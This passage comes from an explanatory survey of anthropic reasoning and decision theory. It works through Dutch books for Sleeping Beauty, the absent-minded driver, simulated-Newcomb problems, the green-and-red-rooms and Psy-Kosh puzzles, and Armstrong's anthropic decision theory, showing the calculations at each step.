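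Abramowitz therefore has Beauty stake a fraction *b* of her wealth on tails at each waking, at even odds. She chooses *b* by the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for repeated gambling that makes her wealth grow as fast as possible over many experiments. One experiment with heads and one with tails together multiply her wealth by (1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)², which is largest when *b* is 1/3. If she plans on Sunday, she maximises ½ log(1 − *b*) + log(1 + *b*). If she uses the thirder's credences on waking, she maximises ⅓ log(1 − *b*) + ⅔ log(1 + *b*). The first expression is one and a half times the second, so the best stake is the same.

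Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her expected rate of growth can't be Dutch-booked, and gives an example in which a halfer is. On Sunday, the halfer takes a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs her slightly over a third of it on heads. At each waking, she takes a bet that increases her wealth by half on heads and reduces it by slightly under a third on tails. If she starts with $100, she ends with just under $100 on heads and about $89 on tails.

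The result extends the case against halfers to bettors who care about growth, but it doesn't settle Beauty's credence. When Beauty plans on Sunday, she can use the probability of a fair coin alone to work out that she should stake a third. Abramowitz's halfer judges each waking bet by itself, but an evidential halfer would count the tails bet twice and so accept exactly the bets that the thirder accepts.

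### A Dutch book against evidential decision theorists

Conitzer's own Dutch book is aimed at the evidential halfer's escape. It uses a variant in which Beauty always wakes on both days and can see the colour of her room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, there are three possibilities: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halfers and thirders should both give each possibility 1/3, since every outcome of the coin tosses has two wakings, at most one of them in a white room.

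Before the experiment, Beauty can take a bet that wins 22 if the second coin lands grey and loses 20 if it lands opposite. In every white or black room, she can take another bet that loses 24 on grey and wins 9 on opposite. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 however the coin lands. On grey, she is offered the second bet once, so her total is 22 − 24 = −2. On opposite, she is offered it twice, so her total is −20 + 9 + 9 = −2.

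Causal and evidential decision theorists both take the opening bet, which has an expected gain of 1. In a white room, the causal theorist values the second bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24, or −2, and declines. The evidential theorist reasons that black and white rooms are equivalent for this choice, so if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one. She therefore values the bet at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24, or +4, and takes it.

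Her mistake is that she counts her black-room bets only in the cases where they win. If the room is black on Monday and grey on Tuesday, the black-room bet loses 24, but she leaves this case out of her sum because the white walls she sees rule it out. Before the experiment, she could have worked out that always taking the second bet has an expected loss of 3. An agent that kept to the plan it would have chosen on Sunday would refuse that bet.

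She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer answers that we can suppose a neurologist has told her that room colour doesn't affect her decisions. The problem also arises without amnesia, since two people who reason alike, share a bank account and wake in separate rooms would accept the same bets and lose money. The Dutch book doesn't refute halfing itself, because nobody disputes the credences in it, but it removes much of the reassurance that halfers found in EDT. It also undermines Zhang's argument from EDT to 1/2, which uses immunity to Dutch books to test whether a combination of credence and decision theory is sound.

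### What such games can prove

James Shaw designed a game in 2013 in which thirders appear to do worse instead. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses Left or Right each time. On heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. On tails, she gets a single payment for the whole experiment, which is $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she mixes them, she gets $200 for pressing Left on Monday or $100 for pressing Right on Monday.

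Shaw assumes that Beauty expects to press the same button at all her other wakings, whichever one she presses now. A thirder gives 1/5 to heads, 1/5 to Monday after tails, and 3/5 to the later days. If her other presses are Left, Left is worth $160 to her now and Right $180. If they are Right, Left is worth $180 and Right $200. A causal thirder therefore presses Right every time and gets $200. Always pressing Left has an expected value of $250, and a causal halfer presses Left.

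Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, answers with a game without a coin. (*De se* means self-locating.) Beauty wakes three times and gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If her other two presses are both Left or both Right, pressing Right now earns her $100 more. A causal decision theorist presses Right every time and gets $100, when pressing Left every time would have earned her $200. Her credences can't be to blame, because there is nothing to disagree about. She does badly because she can't coordinate with herself on the other days.

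In a further version, Beauty can earn more by holding a false belief. A biased coin now selects this game 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise a simple game that pays $100 for each press of Left. A Beauty with the correct credence still presses Right and can expect $99. If she had the odds backwards, she would press Left and could expect $201, but the higher payoff would not make her credence correct.

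Conitzer's examples explain why a causal thirder loses in Shaw's game. Shaw found that an evidential thirder also presses Right in that game. She loses because she counts the tails wakings twice, as in Briggs's Dutch book. She has no coordination problem, since she assumes that all her presses match.

If the payments from different wakings add up and no choice affects a later waking, the coordination problem disappears. Conitzer proves that thirding with CDT then always agrees with the *ex ante* optimal policy, while halfing with CDT sometimes does not. He thinks this favours thirders but is not decisive. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs, even if she would have planned otherwise on Sunday.

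To remove this ambiguity, Conitzer suggests imagining a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and immediately gets a piece of chocolate if she chooses well. Her other wakings don't matter to her, so her choices should reveal what she believes now. But a halfer and a thirder would choose differently, each correctly by her own credence, and we couldn't say which had chosen well without already knowing what Beauty should believe.

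## The absent-minded driver and the fit between belief and choice

Conitzer proved that thirding with CDT always agrees with the *ex ante* optimal policy, but only in games where the payments from different wakings add up and no choice affects a later waking. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduces a puzzle that meets neither condition.

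A man sits in a bar planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second junction to get home, an outcome worth 4 to him. If he leaves at the first, he ends up in a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and he knows that when he comes to one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

If he can't randomise, his best plan is to drive on at every junction, which is worth 1. But when he reaches a junction with this plan, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 4, or 2, so he wants to leave. Yet if he is someone who leaves, he can only be at the first junction, where he ought to drive on, and this takes him back to his original plan.

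### The best plan and the recalculation

Randomising lets him do better. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². The plan is therefore worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. So he should continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

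Now he comes to a junction. On this plan, he passes through the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so 3/5 of his arrivals at a junction are at the first. Suppose he takes 3/5 as his credence that he is there, and reconsiders what *p* should be from now on. His expected payoff is

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is largest at *p* = 1/3. Switching to 1/3 promises 1.8, against 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon the plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would come to a junction.

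The driver would not actually average 1.8 by switching plans. If he continues one time in three at every junction, he averages only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per trip. The recalculation assumes that he followed the old plan at any earlier junction and will follow the new one from here on. But if the argument persuades him to switch here, it would also have persuaded him at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein found that the only plan this kind of recalculation would not lead him to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

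### Holding the other junction fixed

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. They argued that a driver at one junction can decide only what he does there, so he should hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed at the planned 2/3 and ask whether leaving or continuing is better now. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same test in their original paper, calling it the modified multiselves approach.

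| | First junction (credence 3/5) | Second junction (credence 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The 2 in the table is his expected payoff if he continues from the first junction and then follows the plan (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1). Leaving and continuing have equal expected payoffs, so he has no reason to depart from the plan of randomizing between them.

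Continuing and leaving have equal expected value because thirder credences are proportional to how often he visits each junction. Compared with leaving, continuing gains him 2 at the first junction and loses him 3 at the second. He reaches the first on every trip and the second on 2/3 of trips, so the expected gain and loss per trip are both 2. They must be equal under the best plan, since otherwise he could improve it by changing *p* slightly.

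A driver who reasons like a halfer can't use this repair. He gives the one-junction trip its original probability of 1/3 and splits the other 2/3 evenly between the two junctions, so his credence in being at the first is 2/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he deviates from the plan. If he uses CDT, he settles on continuing about 74 per cent of the time, which makes the trip worth 1.32, slightly less than the 1.33 from the best plan.

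Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answered their critics by asking what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. An evidential decision theorist would make the same objection. They also described a driver who can control his later behaviour. A program picks his action at each junction, and he can either accept the program or replace it for the rest of the trip with one that continues with a different probability. Suppose the program continues with probability 2/3 and its replacement with probability 1/3. If he assumes that he accepted the program at any earlier junction, his expected payoff is 1.8 from replacing it now and 1.6 from accepting it, so he seems to have a reason to reject the optimal program.

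However, the offer also changes which plan is best. Replacing the program lowers the value of the trip by 1/3 if he is at the first junction and raises it by 1 if he is at the second, which he reaches two times in three. If he replaces it with probability *q* whenever he gets the chance, the trip is worth 4/3 + *q*/3 − 2*q*²/3, which is highest, at 1.375, when *q* = 1/4. So even in the bar he would plan to replace the program sometimes, and he was right to conclude from the calculation at the junction that never replacing it is a mistake.

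It remains odd that the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at a junction. Grove and Halpern pointed out in the same debate that he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to quit at the junction, although he would have called it fair in the bar. A thirder gives double weight to trips that get past the first junction, because they contain two junctions, so his credence that he will end up in the disastrous area drops from 1/3 to 1/5. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. Elga says that Beauty's credence in heads can also change without new information.

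### Which beliefs fit which decision theory

The driver's credences follow a rule called generalised thirding. An agent's credence that she is in a particular situation is the expected number of times that situation occurs, divided by the expected number of times she is in any situation she can't tell apart from it. In Sleeping Beauty this gives 1/3 for heads, and for the driver it gives 3/5 and 2/5 for the two intersections. The rule is SIA applied to moments of choice, with the complication that the credences can depend on the agent's own policy.

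Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the driver's case is typical. If an agent uses generalised thirding and CDT, and expects to follow an *ex ante* optimal policy, no single action ever looks better to her than the ones her policy prescribes. In this sense, thirding with CDT is compatible with the *ex ante* optimal policy in every such problem, even when payments aren't additive.

A companion result pairs EDT with a form of halfing that *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls generalised double halving. The agent conditions on her present observation occurring at least once, and ignores how many times it occurs. The driver was certain to reach a junction, so reaching one doesn't change his credences about how the trip will end. As an evidential theorist, he takes his choice of *p* to hold at both junctions, so he values it at 4*p* − 3*p*² and picks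 2/3. More generally, what an agent does on an observation can't affect whether she makes that observation at least once, and it matters only if she does. So the action with the best expected result given the observation is also the one that most improves the whole plan.

These are the pairings that Briggs found safe from Dutch books. The other two also go wrong here, since the causal halfer continues too often and the evidential thirder too rarely. The evidential thirder counts the two-junction trips double in her credences and also treats her choice as settling both junctions, so she maximises (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*). She therefore continues about 53 per cent of the time, with an expected payoff of about 1.28. If nobody can face the same observation twice in one course of events, the two credence rules agree, as do the two decision rules, so all four pairings allow the same policies.

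The evidential pairing must also assume that the agent's choice is evidence only about what she does on exactly the same observation. Without this assumption, an evidential halfer can depart from the best plan and lose money, as Conitzer showed with the bets in white and black rooms.

### Worse policies that pass the same test

A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else. The theorem about thirding and CDT proves that the best policies are ratifiable, but it leaves open whether worse policies are ratifiable too.

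Suppose Beauty wakes twice for certain, and gets $200 if she presses Left both times, $100 if she presses Right both times, and nothing if she mixes them. If she expects to press Right at the other waking, pressing Left now would lose her $100, so always pressing Right is ratifiable. Pressing Left with probability 1/3 at each waking is also ratifiable, because it makes the two buttons equally good. This mixed policy has an expected value of about $67, the lowest of any policy. It passes because the test checks only whether a small change in the policy would increase its *ex ante* value to first order, and the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

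An evidential halfer avoids this trap because she considers changing both presses together. She can still get stuck if the two wakings look different and she treats each choice as evidence only about that waking. Similar tests exist for games with several players. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that every finite game has at least one combination of policies that passes its version of the test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is to compute such combinations under CDT and under EDT.

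An updateless agent would maximise 4*p* − 3*p*² directly, without needing a credence about which junction it is at. For someone who wants to keep CDT, the theorem lets her justify the best plan by her beliefs when she acts. But a worse plan can also pass this test, so she needs some other reason to expect that she will follow the best one.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulation

The wiki entry *absent minded driver dilemma* treats the driver's case as a Newcomb-like problem without a predictor, in which his poor memory links his choices. Newcomb's problem can also resemble the driver's. If the predictor forecasts your choice by simulating you, then you make the choice twice and can't tell which time this is. Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson were among those who suggested that a causal decision theorist might take one box for this reason.

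Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through the numbers. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If you are the real chooser, taking one box costs you $1,000. With a credence of 1/2 in each, taking one box is better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Even a credence of 1 in 1,000 that you are simulated would be enough. But the argument assumes that the simulated you wants the real one to be rich. A person who cared only about her own experiences inside the simulation would have no reason to take one box.

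The simulation argument also assumes that the predictor simulates you. A predictor might instead read your choice from your genes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you could still identify with the prediction, because anything certain to act exactly as you do should count as a copy of you. That is a substantial claim about personal identity, and a defender of taking both boxes can deny that she might be a written prediction based on her genes. The argument also differs from functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere at once. In the simulation argument, your present act affects either the prediction or the real choice, but never both.

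### A predictor that is right three times in four

Suppose the predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time. Taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000, so the best plan is still to take one. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a fair coin. On heads, it fills the closed box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes one box.

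You therefore choose once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A halfer assigns tails probability 1/2 and splits it equally between the simulation and the real choice, so her credence that she is simulated is 1/4. A thirder assigns tails probability 2/3, so her credence that she is simulated is 1/3.

With the usual amounts of money, a thirder and a halfer who use CDT both take one box. They disagree if the open box holds $400,000. The best plan is still to take one box, which is worth $750,000, against $650,000 for taking both. The thirder expects to gain 1/3 × $1,000,000 and lose 2/3 × $400,000 by taking one box, so she takes it. The halfer expects to gain 1/4 × $1,000,000 and lose 3/4 × $400,000, so she takes both. As the amount in the open box rises, the thirder switches to taking both boxes at $500,000, exactly where the best plan changes, while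 the halfer switches at about $333,000.

### How far the method extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist can always find self-locating beliefs that support the *ex ante* optimal policy. They describe each problem with a dependence function, which gives the probability of each action a predictor or twin might take, given the agent's policy.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate by refusing to testify against her sister. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and decides twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only she does. She believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

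*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

We would get this formula if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then with probability 5/6 did what the majority did and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore treat herself as one of seven copies, six of them simulations, and give each a credence of 1/7. Three policies are then ratifiable. Cooperating about 88 per cent of the time is the best policy, worth about 2.19. Never cooperating is worth 2.08. Cooperating about 36 per cent of the time is the worst policy of all, worth 1.68.

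An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues show that if the function is merely continuous, models with more and more simulations approximate it, and some sequence of ratifiable policies in these models approaches the best policies. If the function is differentiable, they can replace the simulations with a rule they call generalised generalised thirding, which weights the agent's credence in being the predictor or twin by how strongly that party's behaviour responds to small changes in her policy. With this rule, every *ex ante* optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT.

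The theorem is general, but its credences are hard to interpret as beliefs about where you are. The same problem has infinitely many suitable sets of weights. Suppose we model the predictor in the original Newcomb's problem as running two simulations and ignoring one. Your credence that you are simulated would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, but you would still take one box, because half of the simulated choices would now have no effect. If the predictor really runs simulations, you can have evidence about how many there are. Otherwise, no fact favours 1/2 over 2/3, and the credence only serves to make CDT's calculations agree with the plan.

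The method also has limits that no choice of weights can remove. The agent must be able to randomise, which is why the driver with no random device could not settle on a choice. Separate choices by the same predictor or twin must be independent once their probabilities are fixed. The dependence function must be continuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a problem with a discontinuous function in which CDT rejects the only optimal policy, whatever reasonable self-locating beliefs the agent holds. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, believes that her act makes the same act by that copy more likely, and gives no credence to situations that her policy makes impossible.

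A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how this can happen. The predictor makes three separate checks, and fills the closed box if at least two of them indicate that you will take one box. Each check indicates this if you are certain to take one box, and does not if there is any chance that you will take both. The only optimal policy is always to take one box, which earns $1,000,000. Suppose you expect to follow it. If you are being simulated in one of the checks, your choice makes no difference, because the other two are enough to fill the box. If you are the real chooser, taking both boxes earns you an extra $1,000. So under CDT you should take both if you have any credence, however small, in being the real chooser.

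## The green and red rooms

Halfers and thirders can blame each other's credences when Beauty's bets go wrong. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a case where SSA and SIA give the same credence, but acting on it still conflicts with the plan the agent would have made beforehand.

While you sleep, experimenters look up a binary digit of pi that you don't know and use it as a coin toss. If the digit is 1 (heads), they create 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0 (tails), they create 2 in green rooms and 18 in red. You wake up in a green room. There are twenty copies either way, so population size does not affect the odds under SIA. With the copies as the reference class, *n*/*r* is 18/20 on heads and 2/20 on tails. Your credence in heads is therefore 9/10 under both rules.

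The experimenters now ask every copy in a green room the same question. If all of them say yes, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. If their answers differ, everyone loses $50, so the copies have a strong reason to give the same answer. You care about all the copies equally.

A unanimous yes brings in 18 − 6 = $12 in total on heads, and loses 54 − 2 = $52 on tails. Before the experiment, the plan of saying yes in a green room is worth

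½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20,

so you would want your copies to say no. In the green room, with your new credence, the same answer seems to be worth

9/10 × 12 − 1/10 × 52 = +$5.60.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that his mistake was adding up the winnings of the green-room copies, whose number also determines the credence in heads. But the conflict remains if the agent cares only about how many paperclips exist. Suppose a unanimous yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected value of saying yes is then −1 paperclip when calculated beforehand and +0.6 when calculated in the green room.

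He took this as an argument that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating on anthropic evidence. The conclusion made him uneasy, because an agent that ignores such evidence seems to have no grounds for denying that it is a brain formed by chance in a gas cloud. A defender of UDT can reply that the agent doesn't have to decide whether it is a chance brain or an ordinary one. The same reasoning takes place in both, and nearly all the good its choices can do is where ordinary brains live.

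### The same conflict without copies

A commenter called Psy-Kosh pointed out that the puzzle doesn't need copies. *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives a simple version. Ten people who want to raise money for a charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, he picks one of them at random to be the only decider. On tails, he picks nine. He tells each person only whether she is a decider. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay".

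| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could meet beforehand, they would agree to say nay, which raises $700 for certain, because yea would raise only $550 on average. But once a person learns that she is a decider, her credence in tails rises to 9/10, because nine of the ten people are deciders on tails and only one is on heads. Yea now seems to be worth 9/10 × $1,000 + 1/10 × $100, or $910.

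Nobody in the Sleeping Beauty debate has a reason to dispute the 9/10. The decider could have been told that she wasn't one, and she would have been there to hear it, so her evidence involves no observation selection effect. If Yudkowsky's case is an argument against updating on anthropic evidence, this one is an argument against updating on ordinary evidence too. Defenders of UDT accept that, since their proposal was never limited to anthropic cases. Anyone who wants to keep Bayes' rule has to find a mistake in another step of the calculation that gives $910.

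### Counting the deciders twice

Suppose the group plays twenty times, always says yea, and gets ten heads and ten tails. The charity receives 10 × $100 + 10 × $1,000 = $11,000, or $550 a game. Across the twenty games, there are 100 occasions when the organiser tells someone that she is a decider, 10 after heads and 90 after tails. If each decider writes down how much the charity got in her game, the average of the 100 notes is $910. This is higher than $550 because nine deciders write down each $1,000 donation, although the charity receives it only once.

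The calculation therefore counts the other deciders twice. They count as evidence, because a decider is nine times as likely to be in a game with nine deciders as in a game with one. They also count as effects, because she credits her own yea with the whole $1,000, which requires eight other people to also say yea. Briggs's evidential thirder makes the same mistake with her wakings.

The $910 is still the correct expected donation from a policy of saying yea, given that this particular person is a decider. But if her reasoning determines what the others say, it also does so in games where she is not a decider. In those games the probability of tails is 1/10, so the policy's expected donation is 9/10 × $100 + 1/10 × $1,000, or $190. She is a decider half the time, so the policy's overall expected donation is the average of $910 and $190, or $550.

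The 9/10 probability would be useful to an outsider who opens one door at random, sees whether the person inside is a decider, and then chooses for the whole group. He should say yea if she is a decider and nay if she isn't, which raises ½ × 910 + ½ × 700, or $805 on average. If a host who knows where the deciders are always shows him one, he learns nothing about the coin, and yea raises only $550 on average. The group is in this second position, because there is always a decider to answer and the people whose evidence favours nay are never asked.

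A decider who uses CDT avoids the double counting, but she has a coordination problem because she holds the other answers fixed. If she expects the others to say nay, her own yea is worth $10 and nay is worth $700. If she expects them to say yea, then yea is worth $910 and nay $70, because on tails her dissent would leave the charity with nothing. Both policies are therefore ratifiable, as the theorem about thirding and CDT allows, and she needs a further reason to expect the others to follow the better one.

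### Dividing the responsibility

Bostrom suggested a repair to Yudkowsky in conversation. An agent who shares a decision with others should credit herself with only a share of the result. In Psy-Kosh's problem, a decider is responsible for a ninth of the donation on tails and for all of it on heads. Yea is then worth

9/10 × 1,000/9 + 1/10 × 100 = $110,

and nay is worth

9/10 × 700/9 + 1/10 × 700 = $140.

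She says nay, because 110 is less than 140, and the two are in the same ratio as 550 and 700. Updating multiplied the weight of tails by nine relative to heads, and dividing the responsibility cancels that factor. In the green room, the same method gives 9/10 × 12/18 − 1/10 × 52/2, or −$2, which is a tenth of the original −$20.

The organiser could give each decider an actual share by dividing the money equally among them and letting each pass her part on to the charity. A decider who counted only what passed through her own hands would then be right to use these sums. Under the original rules, it is harder to say what the share describes. If eight deciders say yea, the whole $1,000 depends on the ninth, so in a causal sense she is responsible for all of it. Yudkowsky responded "Ewwww" to the suggestion.

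The correct share of responsibility also depends on how the answers produce the result. If each copy in a green room makes a separate bet that creates one paperclip on heads or destroys three on tails, there are 18 winning bets on heads and 2 losing bets on tails. Before the coin is tossed, saying yes is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 6 = +6 paperclips, and each green-room copy is correct to use the undivided value of +0.6. If the experimenters instead pick one green-room copy at random and tell her that only her answer counts, her chance of being picked was 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. This cancels the nine-to-one odds from the colour of her room and returns her credence in heads to 1/2, so she refuses the original offer while taking full responsibility for it.

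An updateless agent does not need to work out a share of responsibility. It compares $550 with $700, or −$20 with nothing, and follows the better policy. By the same procedure, it accepts the separate paperclip bets. This is simpler than dividing responsibility and works under any payment rule. But *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives no credit for this answer unless it also explains what was wrong with the $910. Double counting explains the error without changing the decider's credence of 9/10.

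### Prices without credences

Armstrong builds his anthropic decision theory (ADT) on the updateless approach. He starts with identical copies and assumes three principles. One is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Another is that a difference in history doesn't matter if two problems have the same agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities. For example, if Beauty had forgotten her whole life before Monday, she would have no reason to pay to get the memories back before choosing. This second principle lets Armstrong treat people newly created by a machine as if an earlier self had planned for them.

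The third principle is that agents should make the same decisions in two situations if the same combinations of choices are possible in both and lead to the same utilities for each agent. Armstrong needs it only for selfish agents. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object to it, because it treats the fact that copies choose alike as relevant to the choice.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on whether she adds or averages the gains, as with the tickets in the case of one person or ten. She should pay up to £2/3 if she wants the highest total for all her wakings, and up to £1/2 if she treats them as separate people and wants the highest average. The limit is also £2/3 if she cares only about some cause and will give it all her winnings.

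Selfish agents can have either limit. Suppose a machine creates Sleeping Beauty and her exact copy, Snow White, on tails, but only one of them, with equal probability, on heads. Armstrong distinguishes two ways for Sleeping Beauty to be selfish. If she identifies herself by her body, she doesn't care what happens when only Snow White exists. At a price of *x*, she loses *x* with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so she pays up to £2/3. If she identifies herself by her mind, she counts whoever exists on heads as herself. She then loses *x* with probability 1/2, so her limit is £1/2.

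| What the agent wants | Highest price | Acts like |
|---|---|---|
| The most money for a cause | £2/3 | a thirder |
| The highest total for all copies | £2/3 | a thirder |
| The highest average among copies | £1/2 | a halfer |
| Gains for herself, identified by body | £2/3 | a thirder |
| Gains for herself, identified by mind | £1/2 | a halfer |

If an agent's average includes her copies and *m* outsiders who exist however the coin lands, her limit lies between these two. She should pay up to (2 + 2*m*)/(4 + 3*m*) pounds, which is 50p with no outsiders, about 65p with ten, and close to 67p with a million. The same formula gives the SSA credence in tails when the reference class includes the *m* outsiders. Neal complained that a reference class could only reflect an ethical judgement, and Armstrong in effect agrees. On his account, choosing a reference class corresponds to choosing whom to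 include in the average.

To extend the theory to agents who aren't identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. For example, identical twins who believe they will choose alike will do so. If they believe they will choose differently, they reason from that belief in the same way and still choose alike, so the belief makes itself false. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the coin's ordinary probabilities.

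The Beauties' choices may be linked only in some cases. Suppose each has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it 5p more. They can still count on agreeing at any price below £2/3 or above about 72p. Between those prices, the assumption that they will agree is no longer self-confirming, since one may find the coupon worth buying when the other does not.

When agents want different things, they may prefer different linkings. ADT then needs a way to divide the gains, which Armstrong doesn't provide. He presents this part of the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, without claiming it is the ideal theory of choice.

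### Are anthropic theories preferences in disguise?

The table of prices suggests that thirders and halfers don't disagree about anything factual. They may care about their copies in different ways, and talk about probability when they should be talking about values. Wei Dai drew a similar conclusion from UDT, which he described as converting anthropic problems into ethical ones. He saw that a person with firm views about probability could adjust her ethics to fit them, and that a person with firm ethical views could adjust her probabilities instead. He said he had gone back and forth between the two approaches.

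Betting behaviour alone can't establish this. Someone who pays 67p for a £1 ticket on tails may believe that tails is likely, or may have some reason to value money more if the coin landed tails. We can ordinarily tell which by repeating the toss and checking how often they are right. Armstrong argues for giving up anthropic credences on the grounds that repetition doesn't help here, since the result depends on whether we count wakings or experiments. This removes a common way of justifying a credence, but a credence could still be justified in another way. Elga's argument for 1/3, for example, doesn't rely on counting.

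The preference view also doesn't help someone who only wants to know what is true. If two astronomers have the same data, but one cares about total welfare and the other about average welfare, they may both ask which of two theories describes their universe. ADT can tell each of them how to bet, and their bets may differ, but this doesn't answer their question. Only one of the theories is true, just as Beauty's coin landed only one way, and it would be strange if a scientist had to settle her ethics before she could say how likely a theory was. A defender of ADT can give her the probability of each theory before any anthropic evidence, but can't tell her whether her own observations should change it.

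*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes a related objection. The post defends combining EDT with SIA, or with SSA and a very wide reference class, the kind of combination that says yea in the green room. It argues that both rules are justified as rules of belief, and that there is no reason to adjust a theory of evidence to fit a person's decision theory. Someone could still reject SIA because it makes no sense as a response to evidence, but that is a different objection from saying it works badly with EDT. This seems right about belief, and Psy-Kosh's problem supports it, since the credence of 9/10 is plainly correct there and the plan still fails. It is a weaker defence of the choice, because an evidential decider who says yea has correct beliefs but belongs to a group that raises $150 less per game than it could have.

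A 2018 post, *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, challenges the preference view by letting players remember earlier rounds. In each round, you may be copied. For example, there is a 1/11 chance that there will be 100 of you and a 10/11 chance that there will still be only one. You bet on whether the copying happens, and every copy gets a dollar if you are right. SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 that you will find yourself among the copies, because 100 × 1/11 is ten times 10/11. SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 that you won't.

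Everyone who exists at the end of a round plays the next one. Suppose you started out equally confident in the two rules and remember being copied in five rounds and not copied in three. Each copying favours SIA by 10 to 1 and each round without one favours SSA by the same factor, so the odds are now 100 to 1 for SIA. In the post, an updateless agent that values each copy by the average of its SSA and SIA weights bets the same way. An instance that remembers many copyings mostly affects later copies with a high SIA weight and a low SSA weight, so it acts as SIA recommends, while instances with the opposite memories act as SSA recommends.

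The post concludes that our own experience might already favour one of the rules. But the agent can only shift between two weightings that its designer put into its values at the start, and an agent that cared only about the total would never move towards SSA. Copies in the same game can also have different kinds of memory, so the agent's successors may "learn" opposite answers. The post acknowledges that from a neutral standpoint we can't tell what they are learning. The game shows that updateless agents can respond to anthropic evidence in a way that looks like ordinary learning, but it doesn't show that there is a fact about SSA and SIA for them to discover.

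Even if all of this can be answered, anyone who holds the preference view must still explain where the preferences come from, since few people have ever considered whether to add or average the welfare of their copies. Wei Dai's 2023 list of unsolved problems in UDT included whether anthropic rules are really preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from.

### Indexical values

Part of that problem concerns indexical values, which are preferences that refer to oneself. Most people seem to care more about their own pain than about a stranger's, and would presumably care more about it than about the pain of an exact copy in another room. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai considers three ways to build an agent with such values:

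- It could value its own perceptions, such as feelings of pleasure.
- It could value states of the world, with a detailed and permanent description of itself written into its goals when it is created.
- It could start out caring about everyone, and after each observation stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

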